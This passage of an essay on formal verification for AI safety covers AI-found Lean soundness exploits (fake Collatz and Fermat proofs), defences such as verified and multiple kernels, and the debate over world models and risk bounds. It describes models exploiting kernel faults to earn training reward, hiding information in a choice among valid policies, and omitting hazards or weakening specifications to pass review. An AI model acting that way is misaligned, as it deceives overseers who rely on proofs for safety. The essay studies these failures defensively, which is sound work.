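This procedure stops attacks that depend on running code next to the kernel, such as the one Hulin found. It did not stop the fake Collatz disproof, because the problem was in the exported proof itself. Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026) confirm that the fault also affected comparator. A second kernel such as nanoda would have helped, but the sample settings on Lean's comparator page leave nanoda off. The web version has run nanoda by default since the incident.

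The procedure also relies on the sandbox, comparator's own code and the trusted statement. In a test in December, six kernel checks all accepted a valid proof of a statement that only looked like Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers (Karazoupis, 2026, *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

The list of permitted axioms can matter as much as the choice of kernel. Lean allows a proof to replace a long calculation with the output of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) used GPT-5.6 to find a library function whose compiled version disagreed with its mathematical definition. This mismatch was enough to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, although the kernel had no fault. The proof depended on an extra axiom, which a user could see by asking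 Lean to list the proof's axioms. Comparator would reject such a proof unless the user had permitted the axiom. A user checking a certificate with a million numbers inside Lean may be tempted to permit it, because compiled code is much faster.

### Several kernels

Carneiro argued for independent checkers before the events of 2026. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a Lean kernel written in Lean and argues that testing mostly finds frequent, minor errors, whereas soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never thought to test.

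Since version 4.35.0, a single command can check a project with the official kernel and four others. A false proof would hardly ever pass all five if faults caused errors at random, but an attacker can design one proof to exploit faults in several kernels, as in the Collatz case. Each additional kernel still makes the attack harder, because the same proof must pass it too.

Kernels can also share faults. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel in July because Carneiro modelled that part on the official code. Nanoda is more independent, but it accepted one of the bogus proofs that OpenAI's models produced in August. Users also need current versions of every kernel, because the old copy of nanoda let the Collatz proof through.

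### Verified kernels

Two of the four additional kernels come with proofs about themselves. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that, according to the proof, everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of mathematical objects for which all the accepted statements are true. False is not true in any model, so con-leche can never accept it, provided that set theory is consistent. The verified kernel is still fast. It checks the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

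The consistency proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler and runtime used to run it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so running both kernels protects well against such faults, but not against an error in the consistency proof, since both kernels depend on it.

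AI wrote the proof of con-leche's consistency and the official Lean kernel checked it, so a fault in that kernel could in principle have let a wrong proof through. Davis's *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009) shows how to start from a simpler checker. Its Level 1 checker accepts only the most primitive steps of reasoning, and people can convince themselves that it is sound by reading it. Starting from it, Davis verified a series of more capable checkers, up to Level 11, which resembles a simplified version of an established theorem prover.

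Verified kernels also need maintenance. Lean's developers are reworking the official kernel, and Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its proof each time. De Moura expects lean4lean to be fully verified within months, which would provide a third verified kernel with a separate proof. None of the outside kernels can yet check the largest AI-written developments.

### Simpler foundations

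Another approach is to give the kernel less to do. HOL Light's kernel has about 500 lines and barely evaluates anything. Software outside the kernel builds recursive functions and data types from simpler principles, and the kernel checks each step. Lean's kernel handles both directly, and the July fault was in its treatment of complicated data types. Paulson asks in his title why systems such as Lean put so much into the kernel. One reason is that their users want proofs to contain programs that the system can run.

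Kumar had a stake in this question. He co-wrote Candle, a version of HOL Light proved sound down to the machine code, and the fake disproof was part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle.

Moving to a simpler system would mean giving up Mathlib or translating it, and the proofs would often become longer. A less drastic option is to translate only the complicated definitions. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models translates Lean's data types into simpler terms, and it caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent had built from one of the August faults. Simplicity also doesn't remove every risk, since even the tiny Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro admire runs on an unverified Python interpreter.

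### A gate that models learn to pass

The attacks have improved Lean quickly. Eleven weeks after the Collatz fix, Lean came with two verified kernels and a single command to run them all. The speed of these repairs supports the view of a commenter on the forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, who had blamed Lean's weakness against attackers on a lack of effort, not on any fundamental difficulty.

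If developers reward a language model during training whenever Lean accepts its proof, a false proof that exploits a fault in Lean's kernel earns the same reward as a valid one, and the model becomes more likely to exploit the fault again. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, by two formal-methods practitioners who sign as Max and Thomas, warns that a model trained to get past both the kernel and the systems monitoring it would probably be able to fool many people too. Max adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found all their soundness bugs in deliberate searches or came across some while cheating in training.

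Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a wrong AI-generated proof will fool experienced Lean users within a year. To count, the proof must claim a significant result and pass comparator, and experienced Lean users must discuss it for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but thinks experts will notice a fake in time. They can load an exported proof safely and inspect it in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel often fails elsewhere. For instance, the faulty definition in the Collatz proof produces an error when written as ordinary Lean code.

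Thomas's argument is convincing for famous conjectures, which attract experts, but less so for safety claims. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture would surprise people enough to make them look for a mistake. A company that receives a proof that its robot's risk is below 1% has less reason to look for one, because it hoped for that result, and perhaps nobody outside the company will read the proof.

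Even prominent results do not always get the recommended checks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. A month later, nobody had systematically run the tests that the post recommends for AI-generated code. Three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, have since turned out to contain a sign error. This is weak evidence in Lean's favour, because more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

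The robot's owner can at least keep the exported proof and recheck it after every kernel fix. If the proof relied on any of the eight faults from that summer, the repaired kernel would reject it.

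## Judging whether trust has been reduced or moved

If the delivery robot's owner rechecks its safety proof after every kernel fix, a false proof is unlikely to survive for long. But a valid proof about an inaccurate model would pass every recheck, and researchers disagree about how much such a proof is worth. The fullest public exchange began with Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which criticises proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues. Omohundro replied in the comments, and Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers Dickson and several other critics.

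### The case for scaling

For decades, finding proofs took so much work that people verified only small, critical programs. AI agents can now do that work in bulk. In the comments, Omohundro repeats the case for checking an untrusted AI's proofs. He adds that nobody needs a method for verifying arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new systems to be verifiable.

With a sound checker, a proof can be trusted whatever the AI's motives, but those motives can still affect which valid solution the AI offers. If 1,024 policies meet the requirement, the AI could send 10 bits of hidden information through its choice among them. Ammann would therefore also require a proof that the solution is the only one, so that the AI can only provide that solution or nothing.

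### What the Fermat proof shows

The largest demonstration so far concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles first proved it in the 1990s, and mathematicians had expected a full Lean version to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents finished one in 11 days in August 2026. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib.

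A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, explains how the team checked the proof. During the run, a platform checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems used in its proof were correct. The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform as a single project. The build would have failed if the final theorem depended on any axiom besides Lean's three standard ones, which rules out the trick that Trail of Bits used to "prove" the same theorem in a few lines. Comparator and nanoda also accepted the proof.

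Nobody could sensibly trust an argument of this length without a checker. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable estimate for careful people. At that rate, a chain of 29,511 unchecked theorems would be free of mistakes about once in seven trillion attempts.

The agents made mistakes. On the last day, one agent reported that a lemma it had approved was false, after another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. If nobody had noticed, the error would have wasted effort, but it could not have reached the final theorem, because a sound kernel does not accept a proof of a false lemma.

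The agents also took shortcuts in their definitions. They proved several famous intermediate results only in the special cases they needed, and the project's documentation includes a warning against citing these as the general theorems. The shortcuts cannot weaken the final result, because the build derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from it. A reader therefore only has to understand that statement and the few definitions it uses, rather than all 13 million lines.

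A theorem about the robot lacks this advantage. "The robot falls with probability at most 1%" can be stated in Lean only after somebody has defined the robot, the floor and the stairs, so the environment model is part of the statement. If an agent enters too low a chance of reaching the edge, as in the earlier example, it gets a valid proof about a building that is safer than the real one. The Fermat proof is strong evidence that AI can find and repair very long proofs. It is not evidence that AI can describe a staircase correctly, because it needed no measurements and mathematicians had agreed on the statement for centuries.

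### The case against

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that basing verification on a world model doesn't solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

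Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Removing all of the software risk would lower a 50% chance of failure only to about 40%.

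Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer would still need to know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware for this, but that hardware then becomes part of the trusted base.

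Dickson also expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models. AI has helped with proofs as predicted, and since 2024 it has also become useful for modelling software, as Specula's repaired models show. But a tester can rerun software at will, which isn't possible with a power grid or a patient.

Experience with verified software partly supports the critics. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. Two were in the mathematical specification, and one was in a proof that Cryspen's documentation describes as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time, so it had an interest in finding bugs. The lean-zip case is more favourable. Both bugs were outside the proved code, so the proofs had reduced the number of places where an error could occur.

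### What the replies settle

Part of the dispute is about what "guarantee" means. Dickson thought supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can instead limit the probability of harm. Dickson had already called rough estimates of failure rates a much more reasonable aim.

Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact, as with the intervals for the robot's chance of slipping. For a virus, one could check whether any of its proteins would let it enter a human cell, without simulating the body. Ammann acknowledges that this check would also block some useful gene therapies. The check would cover infection but not some other dangers on Dickson's list, such as using gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into a cell.

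Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, proposes a simpler approach for DNA synthesisers. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would need only a proof that it makes nothing else. That proof requires no biology, so trust in the biology moves to the board, where people can at least question it.

Such a list may not exist for software that acts on the internet. A commenter on Dickson's essay accepts that engineers could prove a program does what its owner wants, but doubts they could prove it harmless to everyone else. A series of ordinary requests might set off an unknown bug in a distant database server, and engineers cannot describe a bug in a specification before anyone has found it.

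Ammann limits the approach to fields with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. In response, Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite such closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that it is needed. This is a fair complaint about the advocacy, but it doesn't count against using proofs for a grid. People still disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI passes through systems that people understand well enough to model.

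### Adding doubt about the model to the bound

A certificate bounds the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to include the chance that it is not:

```
P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)
```

Suppose the robot's certificate gives 2.2%, and there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in a way that could hide any amount of harm. The last line of defence is then to assume that a flawed model means certain harm:

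```
0.022 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.0709
```

The defensible bound is about 7.1%. This is the highest risk of a fall consistent with the evidence, not a prediction that the robot will fall on 7.1% of its trips. The table shows the same calculation for other figures.

| Chance that the model is seriously wrong | Certificate of 2.2% | Certificate of 0.1% | Certificate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
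| 1% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

If the doubt is 5%, improving the certificate from 2.2% to one in a million lowers the bound by about two percentage points, and no further proof can lower it below 5%. To support a limit of 1%, the doubt has to be below 1%.

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, its model is inadequate or its calculation is mistaken. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 99.9%, the model is adequate with probability 95%, and an unchecked calculation is correct with probability 99%. The robot's bound is then 8.1%. A sound checker that removes the doubt about the calculation lowers it to 7.2%. That is a real reduction, and it would be much larger for a calculation as long as the Fermat proof, but most of the remaining 7.2% comes from doubt about the model.

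Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with software. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examine a common way of reasoning about failure rates. An expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and so treats a more cautious rate of one in 1,000 as certain. But if the remaining 1% of doubt could include the possibility that the system always fails, the defensible rate is about one in 100, ten times worse than the expert's claim. The expert would need about 99.9% confidence to justify claiming one in 1,000.

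When experts could not agree that the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B reactor met its target of one failure in 10,000 demands, the regulators accepted a claim of one in 1,000. They could do so partly because a simpler hardware system provided backup protection.

A second line of protection also helps the robot. If a separately tested gate at the stairs would keep the risk of a fall at or below 20% even when the model was badly wrong, the bound would drop from 7.1% to 3.1%, a larger reduction than any improvement to the certificate could achieve. The guarantee covers only the case in which the model is right, so the monitor and the gate are useful even to someone who believes the guarantee, contrary to Hatfield-Dodds's remark that monitoring would then be pointless.

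The 5% is the hardest number to justify. If reviewers had followed up 59 earlier models from the same process and found no serious error in any of them, they could be 95% confident that the process produces a serious error in less than 5% of models. The new model would also have to resemble the old ones for that rate to apply to it. Without such a record, the 5% is a judgement, and the reviewer should see how the result changes at 1% and at 20%.

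### When one AI writes everything

Suppose an AI writes a robot's formal model, specification and tests without knowing about a sensor fault that can send the robot down the stairs. The model and specification leave the fault out, and no test triggers it. All three agree, but their agreement is little evidence that the robot is safe, because they share one source.

A test can be much less reassuring if it shares the blind spot that caused a model's omissions. If 10% of models omit a serious hazard and an independent test misses 10% of those omissions, 1% of models go forward with an undetected hazard. If a shared blind spot makes the test miss 80% of the omissions, the figure is 8%.

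Using several AI systems helps less than one might hope, because they often fail on the same tasks. In the audit by Sosso and colleagues, three systems, based on Claude, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5, wrote specifications for 80 tasks whose reference specifications were sound. Even with repeated attempts, they failed to produce a provably equivalent version for 15, 22 and 36 tasks respectively. All three failed on 12 tasks, compared with about two expected if their failures had been independent. Some of these failures were defensible readings of an ambiguous description, so the overlap reflects shared difficulty as well as shared error. The systems' alternative readings did differ in the first run, when Claude's were usually stricter than the reference and GPT-5.4's were usually looser.

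Choosing which draft to submit is a separate source of risk, even when the AI is honest. Suppose half of the robots that come up for approval are safe, and one draft model in 20 contains an error that makes an unsafe robot look safe. If the AI writes one draft for each robot and every safe robot passes, 4.8% of the approved robots are unsafe. If it instead writes up to 20 independent drafts and submits the first that passes, an unsafe robot is approved 64% of the time, and 39% of the approved robots are unsafe. The risk calculation should therefore use the error rate among accepted models, not the error rate per draft, which is 5% in both cases.

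Training can make this happen systematically instead of by accident. If the AI is rewarded when its work is accepted, training favours models that leave out a hazard, as with the warehouse robot's forklifts. It also favours weaker specifications, since a narrower definition of "fallen" makes every robot look safer. The proof checker can't detect either problem, because each of the resulting proofs is valid.

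### How far the remedies go

Separate authors reduce shared errors if they work from different sources and don't see each other's drafts. Ord and colleagues point out that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. Suppose two arguments each give the robot a 2.2% bound and each has a 5% chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time and the overall bound is 2.4%. If the second is flawed half the time when the first is, the overall bound is 4.6%. Even a partly independent second argument therefore lowers the overall bound more than tightening a single certificate would.

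Another remedy is to reward a second AI for finding flaws. The Fermat run shows that agents can catch one another's errors, but there a counterexample proved the error. A critic of the robot's model may only be able to say that a hazard seems to be missing. Specula's agents sometimes triggered supposed bugs by planting illegal states, so the critic's reward should depend on evidence that others can reproduce, such as a recorded trip that the model rules out. If the critic finds no flaws, that is little evidence that the model is sound until somebody has measured how many flaws the critic misses. Reviewers can plant known errors in the model and count how many it finds, although the errors people think to plant may be easier to find than the rest.

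Held-out data, such as recorded trips the model's author never sees, can expose a model that fits only the known cases. This check weakens each time the author learns whether a draft passed. After 20 rounds of feedback, the author has in effect trained on the data. The final test therefore needs fresh trips, though even these will seldom contain a rare fault.

Conservative models deal with selection more directly. If the rules require a model to include slip probabilities up to the highest value the data allow, an AI cannot gain acceptance by choosing a convenient value within that range. The resulting bound is looser, like the earlier 20.5% for a robot whose true risk was 4.5%. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such models can be both sound and useful outside simple settings, and supporters can so far point to few deployed examples.

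Ammann also describes a way to rely less on the model. An advanced controller runs only while a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety. The verifier then has to check only a couple of steps ahead instead of a whole trip, so errors in the model have less time to build up. The argument still depends on a model of what the backup can do, such as how quickly it can stop the robot on a wet floor.

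All these remedies work better if the AI systems are trying to help, and Ammann concedes that ARIA's programme still relies on that to some extent. The programme is therefore watching whether alignment methods keep working as AI advances, and whether it should assume that the most capable models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. In the 2025 reply, Ammann also opposed fully automating the writing of world models, because the AI systems could make honest mistakes or scheme. Ammann wanted narrow AI systems to assist human experts who could audit the result.

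This concession weakens the claim that verification makes alignment unnecessary. A hostile AI could not get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could gain a great deal by leaving one hazard out of a model. The proposals are most convincing when people already have a good model and need a difficult proof, as with much software and hardware, and least convincing when only a powerful, untrusted AI can describe the environment. People can address this by auditing the AI's models, but their auditing speed then limits how many systems society can verify, however quickly agents write proofs.

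### Questions for a finished safety argument

A reviewer does not need to follow the proof to ask its authors:

1. What does the final theorem say in plain language, and who wrote each definition it uses?
2. Which harms are on a list that somebody compiled without seeing the model, and where does each one appear in the model?
3. What evidence supports each probability, and under what conditions did people collect it?
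4. How likely is it that the model is seriously wrong, and what record supports that figure? What is the bound after adding this doubt?
5. If the model is wrong, what else limits the harm, and does that protection rely on the same model?
6. How many models, specifications and policies did the team discard before this combination passed? Did the author of the model know the verdict on each draft?
7. Did the same AI, or AI systems from the same developer, write the model, the specification and the tests? What did each author see of the others' work?
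8. How many planted errors did the critics miss?
9. How often did the team use its held-out data before the final test?
10. Which single assumption, if it changed slightly, would push the risk over the limit?
11. How does the team know that the deployed system is the one in the proof?
12. Which observation during operation would invalidate the argument, who would notice it, and what would the system do next?
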